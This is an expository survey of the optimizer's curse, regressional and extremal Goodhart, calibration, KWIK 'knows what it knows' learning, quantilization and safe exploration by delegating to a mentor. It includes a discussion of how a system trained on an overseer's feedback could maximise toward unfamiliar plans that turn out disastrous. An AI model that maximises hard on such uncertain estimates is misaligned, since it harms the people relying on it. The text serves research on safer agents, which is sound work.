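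The remedy also depends on the prior being right. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, as before, but the agent believes it is 3. The agent then shrinks its estimates by only a tenth, so it expects 1.08 from its choice and gets 0.60. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, point out that selection makes the choice of prior more important. Statisticians who know little in advance often use a very wide prior so that it will hardly affect the result. Using one here amounts to assuming that large true values are common, and it leaves the estimates almost uncorrected.

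*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong essay that recommended the remedy, drew the objection that the adjusted estimates have the same problem. The *AISC team report* develops this objection. An agent whose beliefs are only approximately right maximises a stand-in for the correct expectation, and it will favour the options for which the stand-in is too high. Adding a further prior over the errors in the first one creates the same problem for the new prior. The report expresses the hope that one round of Bayesian reasoning still leaves a smaller gap, and the example with the wrong prior supports this, but only modestly. The agent overestimates its choice by 0.48, compared with 0.60 if it hadn't shrunk its estimates.

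### Demski's case for calibration

Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law that leads to this kind of predictable disappointment. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* because whether the disappointment is predictable depends on who is predicting. By the agent's own probabilities, its shrunken estimates are never too high on average, but every coherent agent is certain of this, whatever its prior. The agent that expects 1.08 and gets 0.60 could go on doing so for years, and anyone who kept a record of its choices could predict the next disappointment.

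Demski therefore also requires that nobody be able to improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. This is calibration for expected values, and a learner can achieve it without a correct prior. If a calibrated learner values options at about 1.08 and they keep turning out to be worth 0.60, it will eventually value such options at 0.60. A Bayesian learner may never do so if none of its hypotheses allows for the bias.

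One commenter asked why an overestimate matters if the option with the highest score is still the best one to take. The commenter is right when the error is uniform, because adding 0.2 to every estimate or halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking. Smith and Winkler's correction would never change the agent's choice among three options with equally noisy estimates and the same prior. Someone replying to the commenter accepted the point for any error that preserves the order of the options and enters only at the last step before the choice.

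Other errors change the choice. In Demski's example, options with scores above 0.99 have an average value of only 0.5. A calibrated learner would lower its estimates for them and might then choose an option with a score of 0.989. Errors of this kind are likely whenever the agent knows some options better than others. A commenter on the earlier essay illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label, which reads 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. An agent that trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

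An overestimate also matters when the alternative is certain. Suppose the agent with the three worthless options could instead take a guaranteed 0.5. At least one of the three estimates will be above 0.5 about two thirds of the time, and each time the agent will give up the 0.5 for an option worth nothing. The 2019 thread also describes an agent deciding whether to pay to keep a whole category of options open. If its estimates in that category are especially inflated, it may pay more than the category is worth, even if it would later choose correctly within it. The best correction depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that, in randomised experiments, the best method for estimating a winner's value can differ from the best method for keeping regret low.

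### Two calibrated estimates and a wrong choice every time

An agent can go wrong even if its estimates for each option are calibrated separately. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between two options, in two kinds of rounds that occur equally often.

| Rounds | Option 1: estimate | Option 1: value | Option 2: estimate | Option 2: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second half | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

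The estimate for option 1 is always 0.6, and the option is worth 0.6 on average. The estimates for option 2 are exact. Both sets of estimates are perfectly calibrated, yet the agent takes option 1 when it is worth 0.3 and option 2 when option 1 is worth 0.9. The agent expects to earn 0.70 a round but earns 0.55. It would have earned 0.60 by always taking option 1 or always taking option 2, and 0.65 by always taking the option with the lower estimate.

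This doesn't contradict the theorem that an agent has no swap regret if it best-responds to calibrated forecasts. In that theorem the agent has a single forecast of the state of the world, such as the chance of rain, and calculates the utility of every action from it. Here the agent has a separate forecast for each option, and neither forecast's track record shows that option 1 does well exactly when option 2 does.

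The agent can notice the first mistake, because when it takes option 1 it gets 0.3 less than it expected. In the second, it takes option 2 and gets the 0.8 it expected, and the choice is wrong only because it underestimated option 1. An agent that checks only the estimates for the options it takes would never discover this second mistake. So avoiding disappointment is a weaker property than choosing well, and Demski's requirement has to cover more than each option's estimates taken separately.

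One sufficient condition is that the estimates be calibrated jointly, so that whenever the pair of estimates is 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the options are worth 0.6 and 0.4 on average. A weaker condition is decision calibration, which *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) defines as predictions being unbiased conditional on the action they lead the agent to take. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that under this condition, best-responding to the forecasts has a worst case at least as good as that of any other policy based on them. Changing the estimates for option 1 to 0.3 and 0.9 satisfies both conditions, and the agent then earns 0.65. If the options were unrelated, separate calibration would be enough, because the estimate for one would carry no information about the value of the other. But an agent's options usually depend on something in common, such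 as the economy, the weather or a mistaken assumption.

### Extreme estimates

Joint calibration is still a property of averages over many cases. According to Demski, calibrated learning can guarantee only that the learner becomes calibrated eventually, or at some rate, so extreme values it has rarely encountered remain a concern, a problem he calls extremal Goodhart.

How much to shrink an extreme estimate depends almost entirely on assumptions about rare events. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction for experiments at Meta, where teams test product changes on some users and launch the changes that seem to work. Simple shrinkage reduces every estimate by the same fraction, so it can halve the estimated effect of a real breakthrough. The paper's method shrinks moderate estimates considerably and leaves very large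 ones almost unchanged.

The AISC team found nearly the opposite in simulations where some estimates were much noisier than others. The expected true value rose with the estimate at first, then fell back towards the prior mean for very high estimates, because these were nearly always errors. The table compares the expected values for an ordinary estimate and an extreme one under three sets of assumptions.

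| Assumption | Estimate of 2 | Estimate of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True values and errors are normal, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Mudd and colleagues' correction, with both variances again set to 1 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| As in the first row, but one error in 100 has a standard deviation of 100 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

A long record of ordinary estimates would hardly help to distinguish between these assumptions, yet they lead to completely different conclusions about the estimate of 10. Leaving very large estimates uncorrected seems reasonable at Meta, where each experiment comes with a fairly reliable standard error, but an agent evaluating an unprecedented plan doesn't have one.

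An agent may often choose options with extreme estimates even if few of its options have them. Suppose an agent choosing among 1,000 options believes the first row, but the third is correct. On average, about five options will have estimates above 10, all because of the large errors. The agent will choose an option with such an error at least 99% of the time and gain almost nothing on average. A calibrated learner that makes this kind of choice every day will soon notice that such estimates are too high and lower them. But this doesn't help if the first choice is irreversible or if each extreme option is extreme in a new way.

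This point was much of Demski's answer, in the 2019 thread, to the suggestion that a system that had learned all it could from its overseer should just maximise. Such a system still has several hypotheses about what the overseer wants. Familiar plans score similarly under all of them, because the overseer's feedback has eliminated the hypotheses that didn't fit. Scores for unfamiliar plans vary more between hypotheses, and there are many more of these plans, so the plan with the highest average score is likely to be unfamiliar. Suppose there are three equally probable hypotheses, and a familiar plan scores 8 under each, while an unfamiliar plan scores 30, 30 and −20. The unfamiliar plan has the higher average, 13.3, although it would be a disaster if the third hypothesis were true.

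The commenter doubted that an intelligent system would have ruled out every hypothesis under which such a plan scores badly. Demski replied that the system could still consider such a hypothesis possible and choose the plan, because the other hypotheses could outweigh it. If the three probabilities are right, taking the strange plan is the correct decision. But the feedback concerned plans on which the hypotheses agree, so it gives the system little reason to trust the probabilities where they matter most. Demski also noted that a system could multiply the scores, using the probabilities as exponents, so that a plan that scores zero under any hypothesis would score zero overall, though he expected this rule to have its own problems.

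### Choosing at random among good options

Demski thought a solution might need some randomness. His main example was quantilization, a method proposed by Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, which should produce mostly ordinary behaviour. It then picks at random from, say, the top 10% of that distribution, ranked by its estimates. No action can become more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so if 1% of ordinary actions have disastrously wrong estimates, the quantilizer takes one of them at most 10% of the time.

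In the example with 1,000 options, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% would choose an option with one of the large errors only about 5% of the time and would gain about 1.2 on average, while the maximiser with the same beliefs gains almost nothing. Demski liked that a designer who is more certain of the utility function can safely use a smaller percentage, and so optimise harder. He suspected that stating one's uncertainty as a probability distribution, however carefully, justifies only a limited amount of optimisation, though he allowed that this account might be wrong.

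The commenter objected that most of the top 10% could still be strange plans, just as even the top 1% of a ranking of every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms would be mostly worthless. Demski answered that the base distribution is over actions, such as random signals to a robot's motors, and that random signals very rarely rearrange a planet. This answer works if the quantilizer's own actions are the main thing that could make its situation unfamiliar. Demski did not insist that this assumption was reasonable.

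Others in the debate thought better-quantified uncertainty would be enough. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal had prompted the essay, held that no Goodhart problem remains once we have properly accounted for all our uncertainty. The commenter similarly expected a well-calibrated system to know that it knows less about strange plans. It would assume that any such plan is only as good as the average strange plan until it had a good deal of evidence otherwise. The numerical example partly supports them. An agent that knew about the large errors would ignore the estimates above 10, choose one of the best remaining options, and gain about 2 on average, compared with the quantilizer's 1.2. But it would need to know how common and how large the errors are, information the quantilizer doesn't need. Demski would agree with Armstrong only about regressional Goodhart, and only if "properly accounting"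 included calibrated learning.

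## Learners that know what they know

The commenter in the 2019 discussion expected a good learner to know that it knows little about strange plans. Calibration does not require this, but KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Demski mentioned in the same discussion, comes closer to requiring it. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008; extended version 2011) introduced the framework. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and its actions affect what it observes. Such an agent can't assume that future cases will resemble past ones, because a change in its own behaviour may lead it into new situations.

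### The rules of KWIK learning

A KWIK learner starts with a hypothesis class H, a set of functions that might describe the world. It also has a required accuracy ε and a permitted failure probability δ. The environment picks one function h* from H and keeps it secret. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The environment chooses an input x and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner either predicts the value h*(x) or answers ⊥, meaning "I don't know".
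3. If the learner predicts, it must be within ε of h*(x). A single worse answer makes the whole run a failure.
4. If the learner answers ⊥, it observes the outcome, possibly with noise. When h*(x) is a probability, for example, it sees only whether the event happened.

Whatever function and inputs the environment chooses, the probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the learner may answer "don't know" at most B(ε, δ) times. Without this limit, a learner could satisfy the definition by always answering "don't know". Li and colleagues want B to grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Because the guarantee holds for any inputs, it also covers inputs that depend on the agent's own behaviour.

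Two older definitions are less demanding than KWIK. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner studies examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution and must then be right about most new cases from that distribution. A mistake-bound learner must make a prediction for every input, and an adversary chooses the inputs, but it may make a limited number of mistakes. A KWIK learner also faces adversarial inputs but may not make any mistakes. If a KWIK learner for yes/no questions guesses instead of answering ⊥, it becomes a mistake-bound learner, and its limit on ⊥ answers becomes its limit on mistakes. Not every mistake-bound learner can be turned into a KWIK learner, because mistake-bound learners don't indicate which of their predictions are unreliable.

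### Finding the cheapest path

In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal and wants to find the lowest-cost path of three. Each section of a path has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The weights are [1, 2, 0], but the agent doesn't know this. Every path includes four sections with the features [1, 1, 1], each costing 3, so only the remaining sections determine which path has the lowest cost.

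| Path | Remaining sections | True cost | Cost if the weights were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

The paper gives the cost of the bottom path as 15 in one place and 14 in another; computing it from the features gives 12 + 2 + 0 = 14.

The agent first takes the middle path, which has the fewest sections, and learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit these data perfectly. Under these weights the middle path has the lowest cost, so an agent that adopts them will always take it. Its forecast of 13 is right on every trip, but it never finds out that the top path costs 12.

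Averaging over the possible weights wouldn't necessarily help. The data don't determine the third weight, and if the agent considers every value between 0 and 2 equally likely, its expected cost for the top path is again 14. So an agent that minimises the expected cost of each trip separately will also stay on the middle path.

A KWIK learner works out which costs the data determine. The features [0, 1, 1] are the difference between [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0], so that section must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The learner therefore knows that the bottom path costs 14 without having taken it. But no combination of the observed features gives [0, 0, 1], so the learner answers ⊥ for the top path. If the agent then tries that path, it finds that [0, 0, 1] costs 0 and can calculate all three weights.

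The same method works for any noise-free linear function of d features. Each time the learner answers "I don't know", it adds a list of feature values that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones. There can be at most d such lists, so the learner gives this answer at most d times.

### Enumeration, coins and regression

If the set of hypotheses H is finite and there is no noise, a learner can use the enumeration algorithm, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. When the remaining hypotheses agree about an input, the learner gives their shared answer, which must be right because h* is one of them. When they disagree, it answers ⊥ ("don't know"), observes the outcome and discards the hypotheses that predicted it wrongly. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis and never removes h*, so the learner answers ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times.

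Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he comes, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who these two are but wants to predict which evenings will end in a fight. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups could turn up. If all ten come on the first evening, the owner can already predict that there will be no fight, because the peacemaker must be among them.

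With noisy data, one observation can't rule out a hypothesis. To learn a coin's chance of heads, a KWIK learner answers ⊥ for the first T tosses and then always gives the share of heads it observed. By Hoeffding's inequality,

T = (1/(2ε²)) × ln(2/δ)

tosses are enough. For an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, this is 185 tosses.

If there are 100 coins, the learner can keep a separate count for each and allow each a hundredth of δ. It then needs 415 tosses of each coin, or 41,500 don't-know answers in total, whatever order the coins come in. The learner still gives a don't-know answer for a coin that first appears after a million tosses of the others, which is the kind of caution about unfamiliar cases that the commenter hoped for.

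Path costs with noise require more data. Li and colleagues give a bound of order d³/ε⁴ for learning a noisy linear function, leaving out logarithmic factors. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, reduce this to order d/ε⁴ under slightly different assumptions. Their learner keeps a d × d matrix

Q = (I + Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹,

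where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the inputs for which it has answered ⊥. The vector Qx is long if x points in a direction the learner has rarely observed. The learner answers ⊥ whenever the length of Qx exceeds a threshold α, and otherwise gives its estimate.

The proof tracks the sum of the diagonal entries of Q, which starts at d and stays positive. If no input is longer than 1, each don't-know answer lowers this sum by at least α²/2, so there can be at most 2d/α² such answers. To keep the effect of the noise within ε, α has to be roughly proportional to ε², which gives the ε⁴ in the bound.

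*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) reports a much better bound, of order d/ε², for an environment that has to fix all the inputs in advance. With ten features and an ε of 0.1, the three bounds are 10 million, 100,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent whose actions affect its inputs can't rely on the lowest figure.

### Problems where certainty takes too long

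Some problems are easy for a mistake-bound learner but very hard for a KWIK learner. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens at only one setting. A learner that predicts the lock will stay shut until it sees it open makes at most one mistake, because it then knows the setting. A KWIK learner can't rule out any setting it hasn't seen, so it may have to say "I don't know" 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, use such rules, which are true of exactly one input, to show how restrictive the KWIK definition is.

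The same happens with conjunctions, rules such as "the lock opens if switch 3 is up and switch 7 is down". With n switches, a learner that predicts "shut" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. From the first mistake it learns one setting that opens the lock, and from each later mistake it learns that at least one more switch doesn't matter. But a conjunction may involve every switch, as with the first lock, so a KWIK learner may have to answer "don't know" exponentially many times. In 2008 Li, Littman and Walsh gave a lower bound of order 2^(n/2), which they raised to order 2^n in 2011.

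An expected-utility maximiser would find most of these don't-know answers pointless. If all settings are equally likely, each has about a one in a million chance of opening the lock, which for most purposes is as good as knowing that it won't. The KWIK definition doesn't use these probabilities. Its strictness makes sense if the lock is wired to a bomb, but an agent that applied it to every decision would hardly ever have an answer.

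Sayedi and colleagues therefore let the learner make up to k mistakes, and they assume that it sees the right answer after every round. Suppose there are a million hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. It gives the majority's answer if fewer than 1,000 of the remaining hypotheses disagree, and otherwise it says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner can say it at most 1,000 times before the mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, and enumeration then needs fewer than 1,000 more "I don't know" answers.

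Adjusting the threshold along the way reduces the total from 2,000 to about √(2|H|), or 1,414. In general, allowing k mistakes reduces the bound to (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)). With a million hypotheses, a learner needs at most 300 don't-know answers if it may make two mistakes, and at most 60 if it may make five. The problem is equivalent to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to go up floor by floor, but with two, 14 drops are enough for a building of 100 floors.

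This algorithm has to examine every hypothesis, which is impractical for large classes. Sayedi and colleagues also give fast methods for some classes, including rules like "the alarm sounds if switch 2 or switch 5 is on". With n switches, their simplest method makes some number M of mistakes, at most n/2, and gives at most n − 2M don't-know answers. Mistakes and don't-know answers together never exceed n, the number of mistakes that a learner without the don't-know option may make. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, later found a near-optimal trade-off for such rules.

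### When the right hypothesis is missing

Li and colleagues also show how to combine KWIK learners that make different assumptions. In their example, one learner assumes that the output is the distance from the input to some unknown point, and another that the output lies on a straight line. The first two inputs are 2 and 8, with outputs 2 and 4. The distance learner infers that the point is 4, and the line learner that the output is x/3 + 4/3. For an input of 1, they predict 3 and 5/3 respectively, both with certainty. The combined learner outputs ⊥ because they disagree, then observes that the correct output is 3 and drops the line learner.

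On its own, the line learner would have answered 5/3. It would not have discovered the mistake either, because under the original rules a KWIK learner sees the outcome only after a don't-know answer. The accuracy of KWIK learning depends on realizability, because agreement among the remaining hypotheses guarantees a right answer only if one of them is true. The limit on don't-know answers is supposed to hold even when none of them is true, so a learner with the wrong hypotheses will become certain just as quickly.

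This also limits how well a KWIK learner recognises unfamiliar situations. If a traveller's hypotheses include only constant cancellation rates, the coin learner will forecast the usual 4% for a trip to an island with an erupting volcano. It would output ⊥ only if some of its hypotheses allowed eruptions to affect the cancellation rate.

Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the definition so that even the best hypothesis may be somewhat wrong. They show that an efficient learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement-learning agent, but learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

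For yes/no questions, even a small departure from realizability can force a learner that must never make a mistake to keep saying "I don't know" without limit. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, consider a true rule that matches some hypothesis except on at most l inputs. Suppose the learner has only one hypothesis and there may be one exception. Any input it hasn't seen could be the exception, so it must either risk a mistake or say "I don't know" about every new input. In general, if the learner may make fewer than l mistakes, the environment can in some cases force any number of don't-know answers. If it may make l mistakes and H is finite, about 2.7 × (l + 1) × |H| mistakes and don't-know answers are enough.

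*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops the realizability assumption altogether. It assigns penalties to both mistakes and don't-know answers, and bounds the learner's regret. If the learner always sees the outcome, KWIK learning corresponds to an infinite penalty for mistakes. A finite penalty seems more suitable for an agent that maximises expected utility, since few mistakes are infinitely bad.

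### The open problems of 2008

Li and colleagues listed four open problems. One was how to adapt KWIK learning to cases where the truth is outside the hypothesis class H. The agnostic version handles these cases but learns more slowly.

Another open question was what "dimension" determines how many don't-know answers a class requires. Zhang and Chaudhuri found one for deterministic learners and noise-free yes/no questions. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, at every step, the hypotheses that fit the earlier answers still disagree about the next answer. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer don't-know answers than this. Enumeration, the simplest algorithm, never needs more, although it can be very slow if there are many hypotheses.

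The eluder dimension is a similar measure for functions with numerical values. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) describes it as the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no value can be determined from the earlier ones. For exact linear functions of d features, it is d, the same as the KWIK bound in the path-finding example. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) connects it to measures of difficulty in other kinds of learning. No equally exact answer seems to be known for KWIK learning with noisy observations.

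The KWIK dimension can be infinite even for simple classes. Suppose a glue fails above some unknown temperature. The environment can always present a temperature between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be unsafe, where the learner can't be sure whether the glue will hold. If the temperatures are random, this gap shrinks quickly. When they are drawn uniformly from a range with the failure point in the middle, a learner would say "I don't know" only about 27 times in a million trials on average.

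Recent research therefore assumes that some inputs come from a fixed distribution and that an adversary inserts the others. The learner is not penalized for saying "I don't know" about an inserted input. According to *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), earlier work showed that a learner who knows the distribution can keep both errors and unnecessary don't-know answers low for any class with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way, and it is 1 in the glue example. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) achieves the optimal rate when the distribution is known, which is of order d log T for a VC dimension of d and T rounds. It leaves open whether computationally efficient methods exist, and whether all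 such classes are learnable when the adversary reacts to the learner and the distribution is unknown.

The other two problems from 2008 seem to be only partly solved. One was to find a general way to make noise-free KWIK learners work with noisy data. In the other, Li and colleagues asked whether selective sampling methods could be modified to meet the KWIK requirements. In selective sampling, a learner predicts every time but looks up only some of the outcomes, chosen partly at random. Research on selective sampling in 2009 produced the bound of order d/ε² for noisy linear functions, but the bound assumes that the environment fixes the inputs in advance.

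### Accuracy in each case and accuracy on average

The base-rate forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every day was perfectly calibrated, but it rained on half of the cloudy days and a tenth of the clear ones, so each forecast was off by 20 percentage points. A KWIK learner with an ε of five points that counts cloudy and clear days separately can't announce 30% on either kind of day. But with a δ of 0.05, it has to see 877 days of each kind, nearly five years in total, before it can forecast for both.

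Accuracy in each case also protects an agent from the optimizer's curse. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value, and the agent picks the option with the highest estimate. The agent then overestimates that option by at most ε. Its estimate for the best option is at most ε too low and no higher than its estimate for the chosen option, so the chosen option's true value is within 2ε of the best option's. These bounds hold for a single decision and for any number of options, while calibration limits only average losses over many decisions.

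The KWIK learner's accuracy depends on realizability, whereas Foster and Vohra's method produces calibrated forecasts without a correct model. An agent that can observe outcomes after it answers could combine the two by checking its KWIK forecasts for calibration. If the frequency of rain after some forecast differs from that forecast by more than ε for so long that chance is an implausible explanation, the agent should suspect that none of its hypotheses is true.

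KWIK learning also treats Demski's unfamiliar plans differently. In the earlier example, three hypotheses agreed on a score of 8 for a familiar plan but disagreed about an unfamiliar one, which had the higher average. Enumeration outputs 8 for the familiar plan and ⊥ for the unfamiliar one, regardless of how probable each hypothesis is. This doesn't mean the agent should choose the familiar plan, because the 2ε guarantee applies only among options whose values the learner predicts, and the best option may be one for which it outputs ⊥, like the top path in the navigation example.

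## What an agent should do when it does not know

When a KWIK learner answers ⊥ ("don't know"), the agent has no number to put into its expected-utility calculation. In the navigation example, it knows that the middle path costs 13 and the bottom path costs 14. If the unknown weight is between 0 and 2, the top path could cost anything from 12 to 16. An optimistic agent would treat the cost as 12 and try the top path, while a pessimistic agent would treat it as 16 and stay on the middle one. Either could also ask someone who knows the roads. Theorems support each rule, but under very different assumptions about how much harm a mistake can do and who is available to help.

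### Optimism

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, introduced a simple optimistic algorithm for reinforcement learning, usually written Rmax. The agent moves between a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to another state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, describe a version for tasks that consist of many episodes of a fixed length, such as courses of medical treatment:

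1. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. After m visits, a state-action pair becomes known, because the observed rewards and transitions are then probably accurate. A state becomes known when all its actions are.
2. The agent builds a model of the world. For known states, the model uses the observed averages. For an unknown state, it assumes that the agent will stay there and earn the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
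3. The agent works out the best plan in this model and follows it. In an unknown state, it takes an action that it has tried fewer than m times there.
4. It updates its counts and starts again.

If the plan has almost no chance of reaching an unknown state during an episode, the model is accurate about nearly everything the agent will encounter, so the plan earns about what the model predicts. The model rarely undervalues a plan, because it assigns unknown states the highest possible reward. The plan with the highest predicted reward is therefore nearly as good as the best plan in reality. If the plan has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown state, it may earn very little, but the agent is likely to learn something.

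The limit on don't-know answers implies a limit on poor episodes. With S states and A actions, the agent can make at most B = m × S × A visits to unknown pairs. Call an episode poor if the plan's expected reward per step is more than 2ε below the best possible. Inaccuracies in the known part of the model account for at most ε of this shortfall, so in a poor episode the agent must have a probability of at least ε of visiting an unknown pair. Each poor episode therefore adds at least ε to the expected number of such visits. Since that number cannot exceed B, the expected number of poor episodes is at most B/ε.

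The agent can use any KWIK learner that gives at most B don't-know answers, not just one that counts visits, and a better learner directly reduces the number of poor episodes. Modi and colleagues use this for patients who each respond as a known mixture of a few unknown basic patterns. A KWIK learner for linear functions can then apply what it learns from one patient to the others. The bounds are very loose. For 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of ten steps, with an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the formula for the counting version requires about 17 million visits to each state-action pair and allows about 7 billion poor episodes, though Modi and colleagues did not try to make these numbers small.

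Rmax is only suitable if the agent can survive its visits to unknown states. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. Action a earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. Action b takes it to another state, where it earns 0 forever whatever it does. Rmax doesn't treat the first state as known until it has tried both actions m times, so it takes b, even if a has earned the maximum reward every time.

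No other method of trial and error can solve this problem either, because a and b could be swapped in a second world, and an agent that starts with no information can't tell which world it is in. Most regret bounds therefore assume that there are no traps, or that the agent returns to the start after each episode, as in the version of Rmax above. Other bounds compare the agent only with what it could still have earned from its current position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent stuck in the bad state then counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally good. Optimism is a sensible rule when mistakes can be undone, as when a commuter tries a new route to work, but not for a surgical robot, whose mistakes can be permanent.

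### Recognising when to ask

An agent that can ask for help must recognise when it needs help. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls this problem inductive ambiguity identification. The aim is for the agent to notice when the data so far do not determine the right answer, and to ask a person only then.

In an old story, the US Army trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well, and the researchers found that every Soviet tank had been photographed in sunshine and every American one under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich described a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier identified insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides.

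If a KWIK learner had one hypothesis based on tank type and another based on brightness, it would output ⊥ ("I don't know") for an American tank in sunshine, and a person could then supply the label. Taylor and colleagues consider this a promising start, but efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. The agnostic version doesn't require any of its hypotheses to be correct, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear functions.

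They also discuss conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels and ensures that the set contains the right one about 95% of the time. For an ambiguous photograph, the set would usually contain both kinds of tank. But one error in twenty is too many if a single error can be disastrous. The method also assumes that the cases were equally likely to come in any order, which is false if the Soviets start disguising their tanks after hearing about the system.

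Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes a KWIK learner that uses 100 experts instead of hypotheses to predict how a person will answer questions. It asks the person whenever the experts with good records disagree by more than ε. One expert must be good enough that the learner can't improve on it, but it doesn't have to be exactly right. This learner makes reliable predictions, but an agent also needs to know how much reward it will lose and how often it will have to ask.

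### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who then acts while the agent watches. The advisor must be "sane", meaning they never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state they have at least some fixed chance of taking the best long-term action. The agent has N hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor, and one of them is true.

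The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, and until the interval ends it aims to follow the policy that is best under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action according to every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. In the example with two worlds, one delegation is enough, because the advisor takes action a only in the world where a is safe.

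Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor of γ for each step of delay, so the agent effectively plans about T = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Its total regret relative to the best possible policy grows at most as T^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates grows at most as T^(1/4). The agent can therefore do much better than its advisor, who might choose at random among the safe actions. But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, N, roughly as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, so the bound is lower than the worst possible regret only when T exceeds about a trillion.

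### Avoiding catastrophe without a model of the world

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no hypotheses about the world. In each round the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent aims to maximise the product of its payoffs. A 99.9% chance of safety in each round gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

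The main assumption is local generalization. If the agent copies what the mentor did for a similar input, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from that under the mentor's own choice for the current input by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. They divide the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section does not help the agent identify the safe action in the next.

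With 10,000 sections and L equal to 1, the wrong action has a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe in the middle of a section, falling to zero at the edges. An agent that faces a million random inputs and may ask 1,000 times can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the others it has to guess, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe on all million inputs is about 1 in 77,000.

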